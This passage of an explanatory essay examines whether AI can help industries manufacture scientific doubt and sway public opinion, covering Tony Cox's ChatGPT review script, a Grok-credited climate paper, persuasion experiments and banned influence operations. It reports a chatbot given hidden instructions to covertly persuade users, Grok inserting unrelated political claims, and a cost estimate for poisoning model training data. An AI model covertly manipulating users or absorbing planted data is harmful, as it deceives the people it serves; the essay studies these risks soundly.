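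Another new law, California's AB 1736, applies whether or not a campaign uses AI. The state already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or using people's names without permission. The new law, signed on 13 July 2026, extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists, according to the California Assembly (2026). It therefore targets the companies that pay for campaigns, which the New York settlements did not reach, but it protects state officials and may not cover a regional air board. Enforcement is also uncertain. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the air-quality emails, but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case in spring 2026.

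Federal officials are still working out their approach. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) announced steps to help agencies deal with mass comments, shortly before a change of administration. In April 2026 the Administrative Conference began looking for consultants to study how agencies process comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October the Conference asked the public for views, but agencies will be free to ignore any recommendations it makes.

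## Can AI manufacture scientific doubt?

Federal agencies have to answer good arguments, and companies have often made theirs in scientific papers. To cast doubt on a hazard, a company would choose a favourable research question, reanalyse unwelcome data, write reviews, publish the resulting papers in journals and cite them to regulators. AI systems can now do much of the work of choosing questions, reanalysing data and writing reviews. Getting papers published and persuading regulators with them still depend on editors and officials, who usually want to know who is behind a paper.

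### From the question to the regulator

A sponsor that funds enough studies will eventually get one that misses the harm. Cost used to limit how many studies a sponsor could fund, but public datasets remove most of that cost. Anyone can download the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which the US government combines interviews with medical tests. In 2025 Suchak, Spick and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that about four papers a year had used the survey to link one factor with one health condition until 2021. They counted 190 such papers from the start of 2024 to early October, many written to the same formula. Of 28 papers on depression, only 13 still had a statistically significant result after the researchers corrected for the number of links tested.

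Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell papers to academics who need publications, were behind the papers, but could not prove it. Nothing suggests that these papers were written to defend a product. But a company could use the same method to find other factors associated with a disease its product causes, much as the tobacco companies' committee did when it funded research on heredity.

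Anyone reanalysing a study must make choices, such as whom to exclude and which variables to adjust for. Ten choices with two defensible options each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 analyses. The consultants who reworked the beryllium data had to try alternatives themselves, whereas an AI agent could run all 1,024 and report the most convenient one. But the agent would first need the data, and the Medicare records behind much American research on air pollution are confidential. The data-access law that Philip Morris supported in 1998 exempts private medical information.

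Language models can draft a literature review in hours, though judging the studies is harder than summarising them. In May 2025 the review software AutoLit used AI to extract figures from papers but left people to judge the papers' quality, according to *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*.

An agent can also submit a manuscript to one journal after another. Respectable journals ask about affiliations and financial interests and send papers to expert reviewers, so a weak paper is easier to place in a weak journal. An agent could then easily attach relevant papers to a comment on every part of a proposed rule, though the agency would still decide how much weight they deserved. EPA now uses AI in its chemical reviews, but its policy forbids staff to rely on AI answers without thorough verification, according to E&E News' *EPA leans on AI to spur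 faster chemical reviews*. Without that verification, many similar papers could bias the AI summary an official reads.

### Tony Cox's research assistant

Tony Cox, a risk analyst in Denver, chaired the EPA's outside advisers on air quality during President Trump's first term. He has long argued that epidemiologists confuse correlation with causation when they link fine soot particles, known as PM2.5, to deaths.

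*Causal reasoning about epidemiological associations in conversational AI* (Cox, 2023) describes how Cox questioned ChatGPT about fine particle pollution (PM2.5). ChatGPT first said it was "well-established" that ordinary outdoor levels raise the risk of death. After what Cox calls "patient questioning", it concluded that this was "not known with certainty". Cox took the change as a sign that sustained questioning can improve a model's reasoning. But the two answers hardly conflict, since scientists can establish something well without being certain of it, and a chatbot may change its answer simply because the user keeps pushing. A useful check would be to question it just as patiently about smoking and lung cancer, where most of the evidence in people is also observational.

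The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the main trade association for US chemical manufacturers, gave Cox's firm seed funding in 2022 and 2023 to develop a tool that reviews epidemiological papers. *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (Cox 2023) describes how a script gives ChatGPT one section of a paper at a time, with written questions about each. The script stores the answers, usually as tables, and pastes them into later questions, so criticisms of a study's design inform the review of its conclusions. ChatGPT reviews the abstract last.

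Cox tried the tool on a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, who had followed 68.5 million people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. They found that cutting PM2.5 by 10 micrograms per cubic metre lowered the risk of death by 6% to 7%. They estimated that reducing the legal limit from 12 micrograms to 10 would save about 143,000 lives in a decade. ChatGPT's first assessment was that the data and methods lent "substantial support" to the conclusions. Its assessment after working through the script was that the case for a stricter limit rested on "potential biases, unverified assumptions, and key confounders". A confounder is another factor, such as poverty, that could explain both the exposure and the deaths.

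Between the two verdicts, Cox changed his questions but gave ChatGPT no new evidence about soot. In one question, he warned that the discussion section "may contain unwarranted or inadequately supported claims" and asked for caveats. In the published questions, he repeatedly asks for limitations and conflicting evidence, and hardly ever for outside evidence that supports the study.

Cox acknowledges several mistakes by ChatGPT. It criticised Wu and colleagues for running several statistical models without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they had run them to check that the result held up. Cox calls another comment so generic that it was "almost useless", and thinks the review was too gentle about the modelling. The summary also recommended propensity-score matching, a way of comparing similar groups, when the researchers had already used a version of it.

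The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group critical of fossil-fuel companies, obtained Cox's emails through public-records requests, and the *Guardian* reported on them in 2025. According to a summary of that report, Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt*, the emails show Cox working with industry groups, including Exxon and Chevron. Critics feared that the tool would automate industry's old ways of sowing doubt. Chris Frey, who led EPA's research office under President Biden, said that science denial often contains valid points but relies on "overemphasis or omission".

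Cox presents the tool as an assistant for authors who want to improve their drafts, and says nobody should use it on a manuscript without the authors' informed consent. He disclosed ACC's funding and states that the questions, methods and conclusions were his alone. He also argues that a written script exposes a reviewer's biases, because people can debate the questions before anyone applies them to a paper. This openness is better than the secrecy of the tobacco industry's lawyers, who hid their role in research, and it lets critics see that Cox drew his questions from an article attacking an EPA risk assessment.

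*Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”*, Cox's project summary for ACC, lists regulatory decisions among the tool's intended uses. A trial with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few took part, but ACC expanded the project in 2024 and again in 2025. A second tool compares groups of papers. *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles* (Cox, 2025) tests it on four papers about formaldehyde and leukaemia.

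In 2024 EPA's IRIS programme, which assesses the hazards of industrial chemicals, concluded that formaldehyde causes one type of leukaemia. In February 2026 ACC's president, Chris Jahn, said it was time to "eliminate IRIS once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026).

### How to reject five studies that are convincing together

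Suppose that before anyone studies a pollutant, it is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Each study finds a link with disease 75% of the time if the pollutant is harmful and, because studies have flaws, 25% of the time if it is harmless. One study that finds a link therefore triples the odds of harm (0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3), from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75% chance. A reviewer who wants 95% certainty can fairly call the harm unproven.

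Four more studies find the same link. A reviewer who examines each one alone rejects it for failing the 95% test, for the same reason as the first. But if the errors in all five studies are independent, the odds multiply to 3⁵ = 243:1, a 99.6% chance of harm.

Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw would make all five studies find a link whatever the truth. The odds are then

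(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.75⁵) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25⁵) ≈ 5.4

| Evidence | Chance that the pollutant is harmful |
|---|---|
| No studies | 50% |
| Any one of the five, judged alone | 75% |
| All five, with independent errors | 99.6% |
| All five, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 84% |

A plausible weakness shared by all the studies is a serious objection to their combined case, while a different weakness in each does little to undermine it. For PM2.5, the obvious candidate for a shared weakness is poverty, because poorer people often breathe dirtier air and die younger for other reasons.

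This is why researchers value different kinds of evidence. *Invisible exposure, visible harm* describes experiments in which people who breathed polluted air under controlled conditions developed short-term changes in their blood vessels and clotting. Poverty cannot explain those results, or similar ones in animals. In several places, life expectancy or death rates also improved after pollution fell. However, when researchers reanalysed Ireland's bans on coal, they found clear reductions in deaths from respiratory disease but weaker evidence that deaths from heart disease fell. The EPA and the American Heart Association still concluded from the evidence as a whole that PM2.5 causes cardiovascular harm.

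Asking for more evidence can be reasonable. *Applying Nonparametric Methods to Analyses of Short-Term Fine Particulate Matter Exposure* notes that few studies of pollution and health have used formal methods of causal analysis. Newer studies have begun to use them. One, *A Multipollutant Approach to Estimating Causal Effects of Air Pollution Mixtures*, found that PM2.5 was the main driver of the link between pollution and deaths in a large Dutch group. But Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, warn that relying on a single formal approach would narrow the evidence that counts in public health decisions.

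Cox's script sets a standard that very large studies cannot meet. One of its questions gives "individual-level data with accurately measured variables" as an example of adequate testing, but a study of 68.5 million people cannot give each of them an air monitor. Plastics researchers complain of similar demands. In *Manufactured Doubt* (Bounfour, 2024), microplastics researcher Martin Wagner says that industry's criteria are so strict that no published study could meet all of them.

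### What a fair automated critique would do

A fair tool would ask the same questions about studies that find no harm. *Estimating the causal effect of annual PM2.5 exposure on mortality rates* discusses one that found no increase in deaths among 32,119 Medicare patients. That study followed them for only a year, and few died, so it could easily have missed a real effect. A tool that looks for reasons to doubt a link may never mention this weakness.

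It would also estimate how much each flaw matters. Epidemiologists can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio *R*, the answer, called the E-value, is

*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

If soot raises the risk of death by 7%, *R* is 1.07 and the E-value is about 1.34. A confounder that was 34% more common in dirtier areas and raised the risk of death by 34% would be roughly strong enough to explain the whole increase. A confounder needn't be very strong to do that, so Cox is right to worry about confounders in any one study. But a number is more useful to authors and regulators than a warning about "potential" bias, because they can check whether income or smoking is that strong after the adjustments already made.

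The people running the tool could measure its errors by planting mistakes in some papers and leaving others alone, then counting what it missed and what it wrongly flagged. Cox's paper doesn't include a formal evaluation. Disclosure also matters, and for health guidelines drafted with AI, *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to report the prompts, the role they gave the AI and whether they checked it for bias. Cox published his script, so he discloses his prompts better than most researchers who use AI.

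Finally, a fair critique would judge the studies together and state in advance what evidence would be enough. Cox's second tool partly does this by looking for agreement between papers, but the result depends on who chooses them. Four articles on formaldehyde are a small part of the evidence, and a sponsor could choose four that disagree.

### A climate paper credited to Grok

In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025). The paper listed Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author. The four human authors included Willie Soon, who had received funding from fossil-fuel companies for earlier research, and Franklin Soon of Marblehead High School. The journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission.

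The paper argues that human emissions are only 4% of the carbon entering the air each year and that nature quickly absorbs them. But by its own figures, humans emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and nature absorbs about 8 billion, which leaves about 2 billion to accumulate every year. It also gives total human emissions since 1750 as 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about three times the accepted figure. The authors probably confused carbon with carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much.

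Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that the journal is published by the Norwegian Climate Realists, a group that opposes mainstream climate science, and is not listed in several major databases of scientific journals. A blog post promoting the paper still drew more than a million views. The Alaska Legislature's website hosts a copy, though it isn't clear who submitted it. The paper's authors called criticism by the news agency AFP a "baseless, politically motivated attack", according to Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*. Nobody has shown that a company paid for the paper, and it could have cost very little to produce.

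Other AI-written papers have reached ordinary search results. In 2024 Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for stock phrases that ChatGPT uses about itself, such as a mention of its last knowledge update. They found 139 papers with signs of undisclosed AI use, 19 of them in journals indexed by established databases. More than half of the 139 dealt with the environment, health or computing. The search could find only papers that still contained those phrases.

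AI text is also common in good journals. Kobak and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) looked for sudden increases in the use of words that language models overuse, such as "delves". They estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were written with the help of language models. The share has probably grown since. Most of these researchers were presumably polishing their English, so the figure is little evidence of how much doubt anyone is manufacturing.

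Large companies could already produce research in bulk without AI. Bounfour counted more than 2,350 studies of plastics or their ingredients that industry had funded or its employees had written, though only a fraction of them are disputed. AI makes a bigger difference to small groups like the one behind the Grok paper.

### Are credentials still scarce?

In 2000 the toxicologist Gary Williams and two co-authors published a review concluding that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, posed no health risk to people. Lawsuits later revealed a 2015 email in which a Monsanto scientist suggested that the company write a new paper and have outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The scientist recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

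The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the email became public. The editor cited signs that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit, possible undisclosed payments, and its reliance on the company's unpublished studies to judge cancer risk. Monsanto denied ghostwriting, and Bayer, which now owns it, says the review acknowledged the company's help. The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA has called that unlikely, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

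The 2015 email gave saving money as a reason for writing in-house. A language model would have saved more, but Monsanto would still have needed the experts' signatures. AI could let each expert sign more papers. Suppose a willing scientist can spare 20 days a year and a review takes 40 days to write. That scientist produces one review every two years. If a model writes the draft and the scientist spends two days checking it, the same 20 days yield ten reviews a year, twenty times as many. Editors might become suspicious of someone so productive, so a sponsor would probably spread the work over several names.

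Companies can also buy the expert panels that regulators sometimes want. Dow hired the consulting firm SciPinion to review whether 1,3-dichloropropene, a fumigant that kills soil pests, causes cancer. SciPinion recruited 14 scientists, who concluded that the chemical did not cause cancer below certain doses. Inside Climate News' *EPA Thought Industry-Funded Scientists Could Support Its Conclusion* found that two-thirds of the panelists had ties to regulated industries.

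EPA downgraded the chemical's cancer rating in 2019 and later presented SciPinion's review as the outside check on its work. The agency's inspector general objected that such a check had to be independent of the regulated business, and still listed the problem as unresolved in August 2024. EPA says it no longer relies on the review.

Adam Finkel, a panel member who does not consult for industry, told Inside Climate News that the published paper exaggerated the panel's agreement. His group of five had split three to two on whether the chemical had a safe threshold. He also said his first contract hadn't named the sponsor. Dow was allowed to comment on the manuscript. SciPinion says an outside auditor helped choose the panel and that its process lets scientists express "honest and uninfluenced opinions". Sean Hays, one of SciPinion's founders, called the reporting a biased attack.

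AI could have drafted the panel's questions and summarised its answers, but it couldn't have supplied former EPA scientists. EPA cited the panel's specialised expertise when defending the review. Where someone checks credentials, a campaign therefore still needs people who have them. At careless journals people can invent them, and Science Feedback notes cases in which researchers created false identities to review their own papers. On social media, AI authorship can itself serve as a credential. Promoters of the Grok paper presented it as neutral and strictly logical, according to Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, although people had chosen the question and edited the text.

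### Can the same systems find the errors?

AI also makes checking cheap. In 2024 a widely reported study warned that black plastic kitchen utensils could expose people to 34,700 nanograms a day of a flame retardant, close to a safe limit of 42,000. But the limit was 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and for a 60-kilogram adult

7,000 × 60 = 420,000

A person spotted the mistake, and OpenAI's o1 model also found it later when a user asked it to check the paper's arithmetic. *Nature* reported in 2025 that volunteers were using AI to look for such errors for between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. At $1 each, screening the 190 formulaic health papers from 2024 would cost $190. The arithmetic mistake had made a chemical look more dangerous than it was, so honest checking will sometimes help industry.

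Models can also recognise familiar arguments. Scientific American describes a system that John Cook and colleagues trained on climate-denial blogs and material from conservative think tanks, with the aim of rebutting misinformation quickly. Such a system should work well on mass-produced doubt, which tends to repeat the same arguments. Epidemiologists could also use AI to run all 1,024 versions of a disputed analysis and publish the full range of results, so readers could see whether a sponsor's version was typical.

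Checking works less well when a paper's fault lies in what it leaves out. A review's arithmetic can be correct even if its sponsor chose which studies to include, and a list of limitations can mislead even if every item is true. Somebody also has to act on what a checker finds. Monsanto's email was public, and could be found without AI, for eight years before the journal retracted the glyphosate review.

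## Can AI change what the public believes?

Companies wrote scientific papers mostly for regulators and courts, and relied on advertisements, pamphlets and friendly experts to reach everyone else. AI could do much of this public outreach, but only if its arguments persuade people and enough people encounter them. In experiments, AI persuades people very well, but most of the AI-assisted campaigns that investigators have caught reached very few people.

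### How well AI persuades

The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who talked with a persuading model moved about 9.4 points further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

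Larger models persuaded better, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but how a model was later trained and what it was told to do mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, despite widespread fears about messages tailored to individuals.

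The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model like that, so a campaign doesn't need an AI company's permission to use one.

Models persuaded best when they made many checkable claims, but the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce more errors. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to make up information made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A campaign to manufacture doubt could therefore persuade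 people with true but carefully chosen findings, like those in the tobacco committee's pamphlets.

Companies used to pay for skilled advocates, and AI now persuades people better than some of the best. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

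AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, so its advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. Participants couldn't judge that information well. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

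AI can also be more persuasive than advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had models argue against raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Conversations with the models increased opposition by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign video. The comparison slightly favors AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and its figure came from an earlier experiment. Telling GPT-4.1 to use facts also made it less persuasive, so that instruction doesn't work for every model.

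Getting people to act is different from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which British adults could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Of eight approaches in the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures.

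Using a chatbot to persuade sympathetic people to sign could matter more to an industry campaign than using it to change opinions. The signatures would be real, whereas Broadband for America's contractors mostly faked theirs.

### What happens outside an experiment

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people when it had to wait for a suitable moment. They built a chatbot service that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. At the end, some of the other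 participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of hidden persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that meant a shift of about 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 for the hidden persuasion. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

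The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered its arguments, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did encounter the arguments still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Participants with the altered chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

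Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers have an interest in it, so their experiment resembles an industry campaign run through the industry's own product. They gave the chatbot restrained instructions. A company could give more aggressive ones, but users would probably notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode quickly became news. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model was less persuasive to people who had reason to think it was politically biased.

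Most of the effect of a conversation also fades, though some of it can last for months.

| Topic of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of social media (a side experiment by Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | about 60% |
| British political issues, 2025 experiment | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Giving to Save the Children, 2026 experiment | about 4.5 months | none detectable |
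| British political issues, 2026 experiments | 5–10 months | about 14% |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was no weaker after two weeks. The sample is very small, so the larger experiments are a better guide.

The last row of the table represents a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have the conversation:

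average change in opinion = share of people reached × average change among them

If a hypothetical 1% of adults had such a conversation, average opinion would move by 0.01 × 12.9 ≈ 0.13 points on the 100-point scale, and by about 0.02 points several months later. A written message that moved its readers by 7 points but reached 5% of adults would initially move average opinion by 0.35 points, nearly three times as much. A campaign with good arguments but no audience would gain more from finding readers than from improving its arguments.

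### Who has used AI this way, and who was listening?

The best available evidence on the reach of AI-driven influence operations comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that resembles an industry dispute. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and they linked to genuine news stories. They used ChatGPT to write comments, edit images, and help with code to automate logins and manage accounts.

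Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. The company put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had a reason to draw attention to Chinese involvement in complaints about them, which many Americans make sincerely. But it had little reason to understate the campaign's reach.

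Others have used AI for similar work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Tobacco companies also used supposed expert bodies with hidden promoters. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini model, for work such as research, drafting and translation. ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

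A firm that Anthropic described in 2025 more closely resembled a modern Hill and Knowlton. It sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries and used Anthropic's model Claude to run accounts for more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X. Claude wrote for these accounts and decided when each should like, share or comment. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

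OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes the engagement that campaigns did attract mainly to factors other than AI, particularly the popularity of the accounts that posted the material. An account with a real following takes time to build or money to rent, even if a language model can write a thousand posts in minutes.

These reports cover a biased sample of campaigns, as the tobacco archives do. Each AI company sees only what people do with its own models, but operators often combine several models with ordinary websites and accounts, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen people switch to open models after its safeguards hindered them. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*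 (2026) covers the most notable and novel activity from December 2025 to August 2026 rather than typical misuse.

It is hard to tell whether this makes influence campaigns look more or less effective than they are. Skilled operators are harder to catch, so undiscovered campaigns may reach more people than the known ones. But AI companies investigate accounts based on what users ask a model to do, so they also find failed campaigns that no journalist would have noticed.

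Governments and their contractors appear in these reports far more often than companies defending a product. That is weak evidence that companies aren't using AI this way, because a public relations firm that asks a chatbot for an article about a chemical looks like any other customer, even if it plans to hide its client's name from readers.

### Swarms, simulations and real people with AI scripts

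So far, people have directed most of these operations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI agents to take over more of the work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The firm that Anthropic caught ran an operation with some of these features.

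A swarm of AI agents could join many communities and make a minority view look like common sense in all of them. People often judge what is reasonable by what others around them seem to think, and they would mistake the agents for independent voices. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a forecast that depends on how platforms and governments respond. They also note that when Russia ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of human staff. But the Russian operation also had trouble reaching people outside a small group, and adding more agents won't necessarily solve that.

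*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated an influence campaign on an artificial social network. The study put 1,000 campaign accounts among 10,000 simulated civilians and ran the campaign through ten phases, from studying the audience to revising the message. It compared the results with matching simulations that had no campaign accounts. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and in a separate simulation trust in public institutions fell by 0.34.

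The researchers' settings partly determined those numbers. When a simulated civilian saw a relevant post, the program multiplied factors such as the post's persuasiveness (as rated by a language model), the civilian's trust in the source and a fixed update rate, then moved the civilian's opinion by the result. Doubling the update rate would double the effect of each post, unless the opinion reached the end of the scale. The simulation also had one campaign account for every ten civilians. On a platform with 100 million users, that ratio would require 10 million fake accounts. Olejnik and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more useful for tracing how a message spreads and for practising how to detect a campaign.

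A campaign can use AI to write posts for real supporters to publish, so it doesn't need fake accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda" and describes apps that send supporters an instruction, such as to oppose a new tax bill. AI writes a different post for each person, sometimes imitating that person's usual style, and the supporter publishes it with a tap or two.

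| Method | Whose accounts | Who writes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll farm | Invented people | Paid staff | Observed, including Russia's 2016 operation |
| AI swarm | Invented people | AI agents | Some features observed; large effects on opinion are a forecast |
| Cyborg propaganda | Real supporters | AI, following central instructions | Products on sale and some political clients; effects unknown |

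Investigative reporters have confirmed that one such product, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The other evidence includes firms' promotional material, which shows what they want to sell but doesn't establish what their products achieve.

A company could ask its employees, dealers and loyal customers to use an app like this. They are real people who may agree with every word, so rules against fake accounts wouldn't apply. Readers would be wrong only about how independent the posts were. Thousands of people would know about the app, which should make secrecy much harder than it was for the tobacco lawyers, though volunteers who believe in the cause may see nothing worth leaking.

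### Writing for chatbots instead of people

The tobacco companies sent pamphlets to doctors because patients asked doctors questions. People now ask chatbots many of those questions. Chatbots answer from their training data and often from a live web search, so a campaign can publish material that hardly anyone reads and hope that chatbots will repeat it.

In *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online*, published in June 2026, STOP, a network of universities and health organisations, warns that chatbots can draw on decades of industry-funded studies and corporate publicity already online. They may repeat this material without mentioning who paid for it. STOP also points to Reddit, a discussion site that AI companies use as a source. Posts there about nicotine pouches increased from 2019 to 2021, and more than half were favourable.

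The risk is plausible, but STOP did not measure what chatbots tell people about tobacco. It acknowledges that the Reddit posts are hard to link to the industry. The posts also predate ChatGPT, so influencing chatbots was probably not their main purpose.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copies articles across hundreds of web addresses. Schroeder and colleagues note that the sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In some of its questions, NewsGuard presented the false claim as true or asked for an article promoting it.

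Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates when they tested four chatbots for a 2025 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test, 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. These references tended to appear when a question was so specific that reliable sources had published little about it. The two tests used different questions, so both sets of figures may be right, but the second set is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see.

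A chatbot has plenty of independent research to draw on if someone asks whether smoking causes cancer. It might have very little on an obscure industrial chemical that only the manufacturer has studied. Robert Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory once dominated research on lead in a similar way. A company that dominated the research on a chemical today wouldn't need hundreds of fake websites, because its own papers would be most of what a chatbot could find.

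Changing a model's training data might also be cheap. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of medical training text with misinformation made a model's answers measurably more harmful, while standard tests failed to detect the change. If the same share were enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the amount behind Llama 3, a campaign would need

15 trillion × 0.00001 = 150 million tokens

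That is about 150,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each, which would cost $300 to write at $2 per million tokens. But the experimenters put the false text directly into the training data, whereas a campaign would have to publish its pages and get them past the filters that AI companies use to remove duplicates and junk. Nobody outside those companies knows how often that succeeds.

### Did companies need to persuade the public?

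Industry campaigns sometimes needed to persuade the public. The tobacco companies needed smokers to keep buying cigarettes, and jurors brought their own beliefs about smoking into court. A company fighting a ballot measure needs a majority of the voters on its side.

But companies often wanted to delay a decision, which took much less persuasion. Philip Morris could slow the EPA's work on secondhand smoke by giving the agency more to answer, and the oil industry's 1998 plan only required people to see climate science as uncertain. In Southern California, seven votes on one board were enough to defeat the gas-appliance rules.

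Most campaigns against regulation, then, probably gained more from creating enough apparent dispute to make officials hesitate than from persuading the public. The small effect in Velez and colleagues' field experiment is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a campaign that barely changes average opinion could still lead a few legislators to think voters are angry, or a reporter to think experts are divided. In persuasion experiments, researchers usually ask members of the public whether they support a policy. To learn whether AI can delay a rule, researchers would also need to ask officials and journalists whether they think the evidence is settled, before and after they see a campaign's material.

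## Would exposure and lawsuits still work?

Hundreds of people knew about the tobacco companies' campaign, and many of them wrote down what they were doing. Leaks and court orders eventually made these documents public, and the companies were rich enough to pay the states that sued them. A few people running a campaign with AI agents would have far fewer colleagues who might expose it. But they might leave a fuller written record than the tobacco executives did, because they have to tell the agents in words what they want.

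### Fewer people to leak

Merrell Williams could steal Brown and Williamson's documents because his job at the company's law firm was to sort them. A company would now give much of that work to software. AI agents most easily replace clerks, junior writers and organisers, who probably also have the least reason to keep a client's secrets.

With the same invented one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak per insider per year as before, the chance that nobody leaks is

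0.999ⁿ

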